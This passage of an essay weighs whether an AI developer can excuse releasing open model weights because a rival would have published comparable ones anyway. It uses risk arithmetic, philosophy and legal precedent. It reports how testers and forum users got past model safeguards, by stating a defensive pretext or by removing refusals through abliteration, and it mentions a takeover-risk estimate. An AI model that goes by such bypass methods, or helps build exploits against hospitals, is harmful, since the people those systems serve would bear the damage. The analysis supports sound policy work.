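In general, suppose *s* attackers switch to A's weights for good and *m* new ones join them. If the chance of success is *a* with A's weights and *b* with the other developer's, A's release reduces the number of successful attacks only if *s*(*b* − *a*) is greater than *ma*. With ten switchers, 15 newcomers are enough to cancel the benefit.

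Newcomers are a realistic worry if A's model is easier to run than B's. Meta's Muse Glimmer can run on a laptop, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. A small model like that may be less capable than B's, and so safer in one respect, but people who can't afford the hardware for B's can use it.

In the third row, the attackers switch but the release still does harm. If an attacker's chances with the two models are independent, he has a 13.6% chance of success, which is higher than with B's weights alone. Adding A's model can't make an attacker less dangerous if he knows which model is better, or if he can go back to B's after failing with A's. A's release protects people only from attackers who choose badly or give up easily. The argument therefore depends more on evidence about how attackers choose models than on how many businesses prefer A's.

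A also faces a dilemma about what makes its weights safer. If they are safer because A trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker can remove the refusals, and then A's weights may be no safer than B's. If A's model really lacks dangerous abilities, it stays safer after tampering, but the competent attackers A most needs to draw away from B are then the least likely to switch, because B's model has the abilities they want.

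OpenAI tried to use both kinds of protection in gpt-oss. According to the model card, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and filtered the training data, especially for hazardous knowledge about biology. Releasing such a model could prevent an attack if a careless attacker downloaded it because it was popular and never discovered what it lacked. But OpenAI's own tests don't show that gpt-oss was safer than its rivals in the hands of someone willing to retrain it, since the maliciously fine-tuned version generally outscored other open models in biology. OpenAI defended the release by arguing that it added little, not that it would draw attackers away from something worse.

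The argument would work better if A could influence what B publishes. B might cancel its own release if it saw that A had won most of the users, and attackers could then never download B's weights. But competition can also have the opposite effect. AFP reports that cheap Chinese open models have spurred American firms to lower their prices and build cheaper models. Kimi K3 still appeared within a year of gpt-oss, although we can't know whether Chinese developers would have published even more without gpt-oss.

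Suppose, though, that B did cancel its release because of A's. If all 100 attackers then used A's weights, we should expect four deadly attacks instead of ten. A would have a real justification if it published for that reason and had no safer way to stop B. Some of the people killed in the four attacks might have lived if B had published instead, and their families could still ask A for help or compensation. But someone who holds the Solzhenitsyn principle absolutely would have to tell A to refuse, even though we should then expect six more deadly attacks. It is hard to see how she could justify that to the people who would die in them.

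## Would the harm have happened anyway?

Whether A excuses its release by pointing to B or defends it as keeping B's weights out of use, it relies on a prediction about what would have happened otherwise. For the excuse to hold in the hospital case, five things have to be true:

1. B had published its weights, or would have done so even if A had held back.
2. They would have been available in time for this attack.
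3. B's model had the particular ability the attack needed, which was exploiting flaws in the hospital's software. A similar score on general tests isn't enough.
4. The attacker could have removed B's safeguards as easily as A's, and could have afforded to run the model.
5. This attacker would have found B's weights, used them and succeeded.

If A were 90% sure of each of the five claims, given the ones before it, it could be only 59% sure that all five are true. A would then not be justified in telling the families that the patients would have died anyway, but anyone who judges a release by the risk it adds would still count the 59% in A's favour.

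### A worked example

Before publishing, A can put these uncertainties into a rough calculation. All the figures here are invented.

Let *h* be the chance, in any one month, of a deadly attack that depends on weights like these being public. Let *q* be the probability that a rival will publish comparable weights if A holds back, and *T* the number of months the rival would lag behind A. Let *H* be the number of months until such weights stop being dangerous, perhaps because hospitals have fixed their software.

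If a rival publishes, A's restraint spares the public *T* months of danger. If no rival does, it spares them all *H* months. So the risk that A's release adds is roughly

*h* × (*qT* + (1 − *q*)*H*)

Suppose *h* is 0.5%, *q* is 0.9, *T* is 4 and *H* is 36. The likely case, in which a rival publishes, contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 months. The unlikely case contributes 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 months. The release therefore adds 7.2 months of danger on average, and at 0.5% a month that comes to 3.6 percentage points. (Strictly, this is an expected 0.036 extra attacks, which slightly overstates the chance of at least one.)

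Half of the added risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that no rival would ever have released a similar model. A developer's claim that somebody else would have done so within months applies only to the other half.

| What A can expect | Months of danger added | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of a rival release after four months | 7.2 | 3.6 points |
| 90% chance of a rival release after one month | 4.5 | 2.25 points |
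| Certain rival release after four months | 4 | 2 points |
| Even chance of a rival release after four months | 20 | 10 points |
| Rival's weights already public | 0 | 0 |
| Rival's weights already public, but a fifth of the attacks would need A's | 7.2 | 3.6 points |

The last row shows that A's release can add risk even when B's weights are public. If a fifth of the attacks would fail without A's model, because the attackers can't run B's model or because it isn't capable enough, A's release adds as much risk as it did in the first row.

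### Kagan's argument from small chances

With *q* = 1 and *T* = 0, the added risk is zero, so anyone who judges acts by their consequences seems to have no grounds to object to A's release. In a 2011 paper, Shelly Kagan argued that they can still object to most acts that seem to make no difference, because the person acting is rarely certain that the act will make none.

In his example, a shop orders chickens 25 at a time. A customer who has no idea how many it has sold has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order, which would lead to 25 more chickens being killed. Her purchase therefore causes one chicken's death in expectation, just as it would if the shop killed a chicken for each customer.

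Suppose A is 99% sure that B's public weights would serve every attacker just as well. If A is wrong, its release adds 36 months of danger, with a 0.5% chance of an attack each month. The added risk is 0.01 × 36 × 0.5%, or 0.18 percentage points, about one chance in 550. If an attack would kill 50 people, the release causes 0.09 deaths in expectation. A widely used model might easily do enough good to outweigh that, so Kagan's argument doesn't rule out the release. But A has to show that the good exists, which it wouldn't have to do if the release added no risk.

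The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that the expected effect of one act can be much smaller than the average effect of all such acts. Shops throw away unsold meat and wholesalers hold stock, so a single purchase may have far less than a one in 25 chance of changing how many chickens farmers raise, and the customer may know this.

In A's case, the slack is other developers' models. Suppose three rivals have published, and each of their models has an independent 10% chance of being unable to do what the attacker needs. All three would fall short only 0.1% of the time, so the attacker would hardly ever need A's model. Dividing the risk equally among the four developers would give A a quarter of it. Budolfson is right that these two figures are very different, and that the smaller one measures A's effect. But assuming independence favors A, because models built in similar ways may well fail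 at the same tasks.

Julia Nefsky's reply to Kagan concerns harms that build up too gradually for anyone to notice a single step. Kagan thought some step must still make a difference. If a torturer turns up a dial by tiny amounts, he reasoned, there must be a first setting at which the victim reports feeling worse. Nefsky answered that the victim's report can change at that setting even if the last turn didn't change how he feels, because there is no sharp boundary between feeling the same and feeling worse. If no step triggers a harm, the calculation can't include a chance of triggering it. This objection matters less for A than Budolfson's, because an attack on a hospital either would or wouldn't have happened without A's weights. It would matter more for a diffuse harm, such as a slow loss of public trust in hospital computers.

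Kagan's argument is therefore strongest when A knows little about its rivals, and weakest when several interchangeable models are already public. What others have released determines which case applies to a real developer.

### How comparable the open models of 2026 are

Leading open models now follow each other quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai published the model on 16 June 2026 and that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, both overall and in cybersecurity. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to The Wire China, and had announced that it would publish the weights at the end of that month. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*.

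How soon an open model has an equal depends on which abilities are compared, so those dates alone don't show that every open model will be matched within a couple of months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives all three models' scores on a general index of useful tasks and on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

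| Model | General index | ExploitBench, in Z.ai's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 54.4% |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on the general index, but GLM-5.3 was far better at building exploits. If Z.ai had excused its release by saying that Kimi K3 was already as good, that claim would have been true for most customers but not for a skilled attacker.

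Z.ai ran the ExploitBench tests itself, but other testers found a similar gap. Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 attempt the same kind of exploit 410 times. It built a complete one 50 times, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Kimi K3 had built none in the July test by the American and British institutes.

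Anthropic also ran a harder internal test on 100 randomly selected tasks. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of them, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. Four successes against none could be luck, so the ExploitBench results are better evidence. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but its report on the tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), cites a CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, that also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

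GLM-5.2 had a stronger open rival about six weeks after its release, if Moonshot kept to its timetable. But a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, neither of the open rivals in Anthropic's harder test had matched it. Z.ai could therefore have made the replacement excuse with some justification in June, but with very little by August.

Even in June, an attacker who could only just afford the hardware for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could not have run the replacement, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture as GLM-5.2, has 753 billion.

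### Why the lag behind closed models is a different interval

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.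 The networks also have no active defenders. In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 also performed level with a closed model from four months earlier.

Closed models made a large jump in April, when Mythos Preview appeared. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. GLM-5.3 very nearly did so on ExploitBench within five months.

*T* runs from A's open model to the next comparable one. This lag starts at a closed model and ends at the first open model that matches it, so it can't be used as *T* in the calculation. Suppose a closed model reaches some level of skill in January and A publishes the first open model to match it in June. The lag is five months, but B might match A in July or not until the following June, so *T* could be one month or twelve.

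The interval that matters for the excuse starts with A because a closed model's filters stay on, so it isn't a good substitute for A's weights.

A developer that releases the leading open model also can't use a short lag to show that its release was redundant, because the release itself helped shorten the measured lag. AISI measured the lag using GLM-5.2 because that was the best open model it had. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, the best open model would have been weaker and the measured lag would have been longer.

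The lag between closed and open models is more useful to a developer that is well behind the best closed models. If open models usually catch up within seven months and A's model only matches closed models from two years ago, somebody has very probably published comparable weights already. A should still check that those weights are comparable for the attack in question.

### Safeguards and the attacker's choice

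The safeguards condition is the easiest of the five to meet, at least between open models. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

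CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that did not state one. These safeguards would do little to stop an attacker who keeps his purpose to himself. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in the joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development either. Anyone who runs the weights himself can also remove refusals. So whether A's model, as published, refuses more or less than B's counts for little in judging A.

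We know much less about which weights attackers would choose. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a security consultant says that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to misuse. Some had found that they only had to tell the model they wanted to protect their company from attack. Another analyst told Axios that criminals could now build their own tools instead of buying purpose-built malicious models or stolen access to commercial ones from each other.

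These reports can support either side. If the criminals were already buying such tools, some of them would have attacked without GLM-5.2, though perhaps at greater cost or with worse results. But they were interested in GLM-5.2 in particular because it was cheap, capable and easy to misuse, and a rival's weights might not have appealed to them as much. The consultant added that much of the AI-generated attack code seen so far was poor, and that many criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. An unskilled attacker is especially likely to depend on a particular model. If A's model is the only one he can get to work, he can't replace it with B's, even if an expert could use B's well.

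### Whether rivals' plans are fixed

In the calculation, *q* is the chance that a rival will publish if A holds back. A can usually observe only how rivals behave when everyone is publishing, which may be a poor guide to *q*. If A's restraint made B more cautious and lowered *q* from 0.9 to 0.8, the risk that A's release adds would rise from 3.6 points to 5.2. If B instead saw a chance to win A's users and was certain to publish after two months, the added risk would fall to one point. A's influence on B could therefore matter more than the exact length of the delay between their releases, and it could raise or lower the added risk.

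Some evidence about rivals' plans is available beforehand. For example, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, had said publicly by June that his company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. Another developer could reasonably have raised its estimate of *q* in response, but the statement wasn't proof, because companies miss such targets and sometimes change their plans.

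A's earlier releases can also make a replacement more likely. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public under a permissive licence. Another company with enough computing power could have tried the same, although it would have had to devise its own training tasks. If one had succeeded, Z.ai could have said that comparable weights would have existed without GLM-5.3. But those weights would not have existed without GLM-5.2, so even if this excused the release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai would still have to answer whether the harm would have happened without its release of GLM-5.2.

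### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the best recent evidence that a rival's conduct can change. The company said it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls. With the announcement, it published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

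During the two weeks, Z.ai did release the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. Anthropic later gave this model public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

The full model's weights came out at the end of August, as promised. IlSoftware.it notes that the licence requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review by Z.ai. Respectable hosts might comply, but an attacker who downloads the files can ignore the requirement. In September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. After they altered the model to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration,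 it refused only 6% of harmful requests.

In the worked example, delaying the first release of such weights by half a month would reduce the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. The delay may have reduced the risk further if the security partners with early access used the time to fix flaws. Anthropic had given defenders a much longer head start by restricting access to Mythos Preview from April, and says they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

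The delay counts against the idea that Chinese developers will always publish as soon as they can, whatever the danger, but it doesn't show that restraint by one developer causes restraint by another. Z.ai's programme for trusted partners resembles the ones American companies had introduced, so it may have been following their example. It may also have been worried about its reputation or the restrictions on open models that American officials were considering, or alarmed by its own test results. We can't tell from one delay whether Z.ai would still have waited if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April.

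Z.ai's willingness to wait two weeks is also weak evidence that it would wait indefinitely. In the calculation, Z.ai made *T* slightly longer and did not change *q*. Evidence of influence would be stronger if Moonshot or DeepSeek now held back a model and cited Z.ai's decision as a reason, or if Z.ai had offered to wait longer provided they did the same. Such an offer would at least have tested whether their plans were fixed.

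### Two arguments against making restraint a priority

Some people who take the dangers of AI very seriously still don't campaign against releasing weights. Their two best-known arguments don't rely mainly on the claim that somebody will always publish.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Those deaths would come mostly from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which he assumed would kill 30 million people. A 0.1% chance would give only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies a chance nearer 0.3%, or some pandemics that are much worse. He stressed that he was very uncertain, above all about how many competent bioterrorists there are.

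Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits of such releases probably outweighed the harm. He put the chance that AI systems will escape human control and take over at roughly 30%, and expected open weights to reduce it by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Publishing the largest models may help research less than he hoped, because much outside safety research uses small open models. Greenblatt did not advocate releasing the dangerous models, because doing so would lead to many deaths for an uncertain benefit. But he thought that people who worry mainly about a takeover should not start a damaging fight with supporters of open weights. He preferred to press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly and remove virology from the training data.

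His estimate compares a world that has such open weights with one that has none, so A can't use it to work out how much one more release would add. He also guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to keep publishing weights once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves unaided. This bears on *q* because, if he is right, the assumption that a rival will publish becomes less reliable as models become more dangerous, which is when A would most need it.

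Scott Alexander gives a more political argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written the month after the technology companies' open letter. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one. He expects that criminals will use open models for some very expensive hacking, or a terrorist will kill one or two more people than he would have without them, and that a ban will follow long before anyone can destroy a city. The best closed models are about six months ahead, which gives their developers time to warn everyone else. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political capital and fail. He also thinks the supporters of open weights have a point about freedom and deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

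Alexander acknowledges that there might be no small biological attack to serve as a warning, because such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly. A ban also can't recall weights that are already public. If it came after A's release but before B's, attackers would still have A's model and would never get B's. A might answer that the attack with A's weights led to the ban, so B would have published if A had held back. That could be true, but the outcome would then depend on how a government reacts, which is even harder to predict than a rival's release date.

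Both arguments are addressed to campaigners with limited time and influence. A doesn't need political influence to keep its own weights private. It could use Greenblatt's claim that the benefits outweigh the deaths, but then it would be justifying the release by its benefits, and would have to explain why it published the weights instead of giving researchers controlled access.

### What data would settle the premise

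The most useful missing data are the intervals between comparable open releases. For each dangerous ability, such as building a complete browser exploit, somebody would have to record when the first and second open models achieved it and who published them. A few dozen of these intervals would give a developer a realistic range for *T*. The record should include the cases where no second model appeared within, say, three years, because in the worked example they account for half the risk. Testers would have to remove each model's safeguards and note what hardware it needs. AISI and CAISI already run many of the necessary tests, though mainly to compare open models with closed ones.

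Past intervals would still come from a period when nearly everyone was publishing. To estimate what rivals do when one developer holds back, we would need more cases like Z.ai's, preferably with public offers that rivals had to accept or reject. B's internal documents would be better still. A release schedule dated before A's announcement would show whether B already planned to publish, and a board paper that gives A's release as a reason would suggest that B would not have published otherwise.

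Data about attackers are the hardest to get. Casper and colleagues explain that many people modify and redistribute open models, and that nobody tracks this centrally. They consider working out where a modified model came from and how people are using it an open technical problem. If investigators routinely recorded which models they found on attackers' computers, and which ones the attackers had tried and abandoned, we could learn how often attackers switch models when one doesn't work or is removed from a website.

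In A's case, investigators have the attacker's computer, so they could test B's model directly. They could give B's weights to testers with about the same skill and equipment as the attacker, and ask them to break into a copy of the hospital's network as it was that day. If the testers nearly always succeeded, A would have good evidence that the attacker could have used B's model, though not that the attacker would have. If they usually failed, A's excuse would fail, even if B had published its weights a year before A.

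## How courts treat the claim that others would have supplied it

Suppose the testers break into the copy of the hospital's network nearly every time with B's weights, and A presents the results in court. Judges have heard similar arguments about fires, drugs, poison gas and coal, and have had to give reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Their rulings can't settle what A did wrong, because courts also have to follow the wording of statutes and the rules of evidence. But they show how the excuse fared when someone had an interest in attacking it.

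### Two fires

According to Jacob Anderson, a Minnesota landowner, a railway engine started a fire in a bog beside his land in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of the great fires that swept the region that day would have reached it. The railway answered that separate fires of unknown origin had destroyed the property. It also cited Cook, a Wisconsin case, to argue that it owed nothing if a fire for which nobody was responsible would have done the damage anyway.

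In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.* (1920), the Supreme Court of Minnesota refused to adopt the Wisconsin rule, under which the victim would get nothing if one of the two fires had an unknown origin. It upheld a jury's award of about $2,163. The court said that if fires set by two railways merge, both companies are liable, even if either fire alone would have been enough to cause the damage. It found the Wisconsin rule incompatible with a Minnesota statute that made railways liable for fires set by their engines even if they had not been careless. It added that the reasoning of an earlier case led to the same result without the statute.

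The railway could have avoided liability by showing that its fire played no material part in the damage. The trial judge told the jury this, and the higher court did not dispute it. The railway lost because it wanted to be excused even if its fire did play a material part.

"Both used" is the same kind of case. Anderson's own account, in which the bog fire arrived first, is closer to "Already public". A court that followed *Anderson* would not hold that B's weights cancel A's causal role in either variant. But the families would have to prove more than Anderson did. No statute makes A liable for careful releases, so they would probably have to show that publishing was careless. They would probably also have to show that the attacker's free choice doesn't relieve A of liability.

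The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American common law, has since turned the result into a general rule. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* starts from the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, even if there were other causes, innocent or wrongful. Section 27, which Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reproduces, adds an exception. If each of several acts would by itself have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. This gives the same answer for "Both used" as the NESS test, without using sets of conditions.

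Courts treat this as an exception to the but-for test, not a replacement for it. Garmisa (2021) reports that Massachusetts's highest court chose the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, partly because the Restatement had dropped the looser test of whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor.

Another rule in the same draft could matter if investigators never learn whose weights the attacker used. Normally the victim has to prove which defendant caused the harm. But if she sues everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed her to the danger, and proves that at least one of them caused the harm, each defendant has to prove that it didn't. So the families could sue A and B together, and neither could win merely by arguing that the attacker might have used the other's weights. The families would first have to show that both releases were wrongful. They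 would also have to sue every developer whose weights might have been used, which could be difficult if some are abroad.

### When the other cause is innocent

The Wisconsin rule still has supporters. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) describes a debate within the Institute about whether victims should recover anything when the other sufficient cause was innocent. Opponents of recovery think it unfair to make someone pay for a harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing.

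Kohn gives the example of Ellen, who has asthma and takes great care to avoid COVID-19. She has lunch with two infected co-workers. One doesn't know she herself is infected, and the other knows she is but thinks Ellen is overreacting. Ellen catches the virus and dies. Exposure to either co-worker was probably enough. Under *Anderson*, Ellen's estate can recover from the co-worker who knew, but if the Institute's critics of *Anderson* prevailed, that co-worker could escape liability by pointing to her colleague's innocent mistake.

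A would be in her position if B's release had been innocent and A's had not. It is hard to see why B's innocence should help A. The opposing argument is that compensation should put victims where they would have been without the wrong, and without A's wrong the patients would still have died, through nobody's fault. That is a respectable argument about how much A should pay, but it doesn't show that A behaved any better.

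Section 27 of the Restatement covers only whether the defendant caused the harm, and another part of the project covers the amount of damages. *Damages* (Sebok, 2024), an edited talk from March 2023, sets out the four rules in the then-current draft of that part.

| | The other cause is wrongful | The other cause is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Both operate at once** | Both wrongdoers are liable, and the court may divide the damages | The draft takes no position |
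| **The other comes later, before trial** | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss | The first wrongdoer pays only up to the later event |

Sebok illustrates the bottom row with a basketball player who has a five-year contract worth a million dollars a year. A careless cyclist breaks his leg and ends his career. A year later, the day before the trial, a doctor's malpractice leaves the player with a condition that would have ended his career anyway. The cyclist owes five million dollars, but would owe one million if a disease had caused the condition instead.

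Sebok doesn't understand why the cyclist should benefit from bad luck but not from a second wrongdoer. One answer is that the player could otherwise recover his later losses from neither of them. The doctor can say that he ended no career, since the player no longer had one. If the cyclist could also stop paying from that day, the player would lose four million dollars although two people had wronged him. When the second cause is a disease, the player has nobody else to sue for those four years. This argument supports the distinction, but it is based on what victims need, not on what the first wrongdoer deserves.

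All of these later causes really happened. The draft says that courts should not cut off damages because of hypothetical events. Suppose A's model helped to destroy a hospital's computers, and six months later, before the trial, a flood hit that would have destroyed them anyway. A might owe the hospital for only six months of disruption. If B's weights were merely available and no second attack came, A can point only to a hypothetical event. Sebok thinks even the rule about real events is too generous to wrongdoers. He imagines a woman who becomes infertile through someone's negligence, a year before an illness would have made her so. He would compensate her for a lifetime of disappointment, though he admits he has no airtight argument for it.

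### A death that "results from" a drug

Criminal law can favor the defendant more, because its penalties often depend on exactly what he caused. In April 2010, Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user in Iowa. Banka, who had also taken several other drugs, died within a day. Federal law sets a 20-year minimum sentence for a dealer if death "results from" the use of a drug he sold. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that contributing was enough, and Burrage received a 20-year sentence.

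In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed this. It held that "results from" ordinarily means that the death would not have happened without the drug. If a baseball team wins 1–0, its victory results from the one home run, but nobody would say that about an early home run in a 5–2 win. Congress could have written the law to cover drugs that only contribute to a death, but it hadn't. The Court also thought that criminal law should be clear, and government lawyers couldn't say how large a contribution their test required.

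The ruling leaves open a question A would want answered. If one man fatally stabs somebody at the moment another shoots the victim in the head, courts generally convict both of homicide, even though either attack alone would have killed the victim. The Court said it didn't have to accept or reject that rule, since nobody had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States* accordingly describes the holding as covering cases in which the drug was not sufficient by itself to cause death.

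Burrage also did not claim that another dealer would have sold Banka the heroin. The competing causes were drugs already in Banka's body. So the case is closest to a version of "Both used" in which the attacker combined A's model with B's and nobody can tell whether he could have succeeded with only one. A might be acquitted under a statute that punished developers when deaths "result from" their weights, but would probably be convicted on the same evidence if the statute said "contribute to".

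Even if Burrage had won completely on causation, he would still have been guilty of selling heroin and could have received up to 20 years in prison. Selling heroin is a crime whether or not the buyer could have bought it elsewhere.

### The last supplier

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it to Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds, including in the March 1988 attacks on the town of Halabja, where thousands of civilians died.

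A court in The Hague convicted Van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but reduced the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted so long.

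The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) quotes the appeal court's findings about Iraq's suppliers. Van Anraat supplied at least 38% of the thiodiglycol that Iraq received from 1980 to 1988. The other suppliers stopped during 1984, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely. The judges said his part would still have been important even if some thiodiglycol had also come from Britain in those years.

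In choosing the sentence, the appeal court also counted it against him that he had carried on for profit while many, if not all, of the other suppliers pulled out under international pressure. A replacement excuse depends on rivals continuing to supply. When they stop, the remaining supplier loses the excuse and has also had a clear warning that others thought the trade was wrong. If several developers withheld models that could break into hospitals and A then published one, A would be in much the same position.

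But van Anraat didn't need to be the only supplier to be guilty. Sluiter and Yau, in *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes*, explain that under Dutch law an accomplice's help only needs to have had some effect, such as making the crime easier, and need not be indispensable or even substantial. The trial court did require that van Anraat's own chemicals had gone into the gas used in the attacks named in the charges, and an expert who had worked on Iraq's disarmament gave evidence about how the regime handled its supplies. If the attacks had used only another supplier's stock, van Anraat would have been more like B in "Already public", whose weights the attacker never opened.

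The appeal court may have relaxed that requirement. Sluiter and Yau read its conclusion as suggesting it was enough that his deliveries were essential to the chemical weapons programme as a whole. They point out that nobody knows whether he would have been acquitted if he had supplied a smaller share.

A later Dutch case concerned Guus Kouwenhoven, who ran logging companies in Liberia and delivered weapons to the forces of its president, Charles Taylor. An appeal court sentenced him to 19 years in 2017 for complicity in war crimes, and the Supreme Court confirmed this the next year. The appeal court did not consider his share of the supply or state how many of Taylor's weapons came from him. Sluiter and Yau find the reasoning troubling, because without that information nobody can estimate the chance that his guns were used in the crimes. His defence hadn't raised this issue.

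International courts can also convict an accomplice whose help wasn't indispensable. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime. Judges at the International Criminal Court have disagreed about whether the effect must be substantial, and some have suggested that the help might not need to have any effect.

Sluiter and Yau would keep actual causation as the normal requirement. When nobody can prove it in a case of mass atrocity, they would let a court convict someone whose help could have made a significant difference, after it had considered four factors. A would do fairly well on them:

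| Factor | How it applies to A |
|---|---|
| Whether the help could have made a difference | Yes, since the model can break into hospital networks |
| Whether it also had lawful uses, and how likely these were | Most people who download the model will use it lawfully |
| Whether it went directly to the wrongdoer | No, A published it to everyone |
| How important it was compared with other people's help | Less important if B's weights were as good |

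The replacement excuse appears only in the last row, as one consideration among several. The second row probably helps A more. An army can use rifles lawfully, but it can't lawfully drop mustard gas on a town, so it was much harder for van Anraat than for Kouwenhoven to claim that his customer might have intended a lawful use.

Van Anraat also had to compensate some of the victims. The criminal appeal court had found their claims unsuitable for a quick decision, but a civil court ruled for them in 2013 and an appeal court later upheld that ruling, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Decision that Van Anraat must pay compensation to victims of chemical attacks*.

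### Platforms and gun makers

Two recent American rulings help A more than any argument it could make about B. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies had aided and abetted the attack by letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It said that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in a wrong, and that the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user and had no particular connection with this attack.

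In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding dealers they knew were selling to cartel traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico had to show that the companies were accomplices to illegal sales. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. They sold mostly through distributors, and Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that they had set out to help. Making a product available to everyone on the same terms, while knowing that some buyers will misuse it, wasn't enough. The Court contrasted this with a drug company convicted in the 1940s after selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need and encouraging him to buy more.

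The companies won both cases because they were far removed from the wrongdoers. The Court didn't ask whether the Islamic State could have moved to another platform or the cartels could have bought other guns, and the companies would have won even if they had been the only suppliers.

A publishes its weights to everyone and doesn't know the attacker, so an American court would probably not treat it as his accomplice. The legal standard is stricter than that of Lepora and Goodin, who think knowingly contributing is enough. But both rulings concern aiding and abetting. The families might still sue A for negligence, which doesn't require A to have taken part in the attack, and the statute that protects gun makers doesn't cover AI developers. The rulings would also protect a developer less if it advertised its model on criminal forums or helped a suspicious customer remove its safeguards.

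### Victims who would have died anyway

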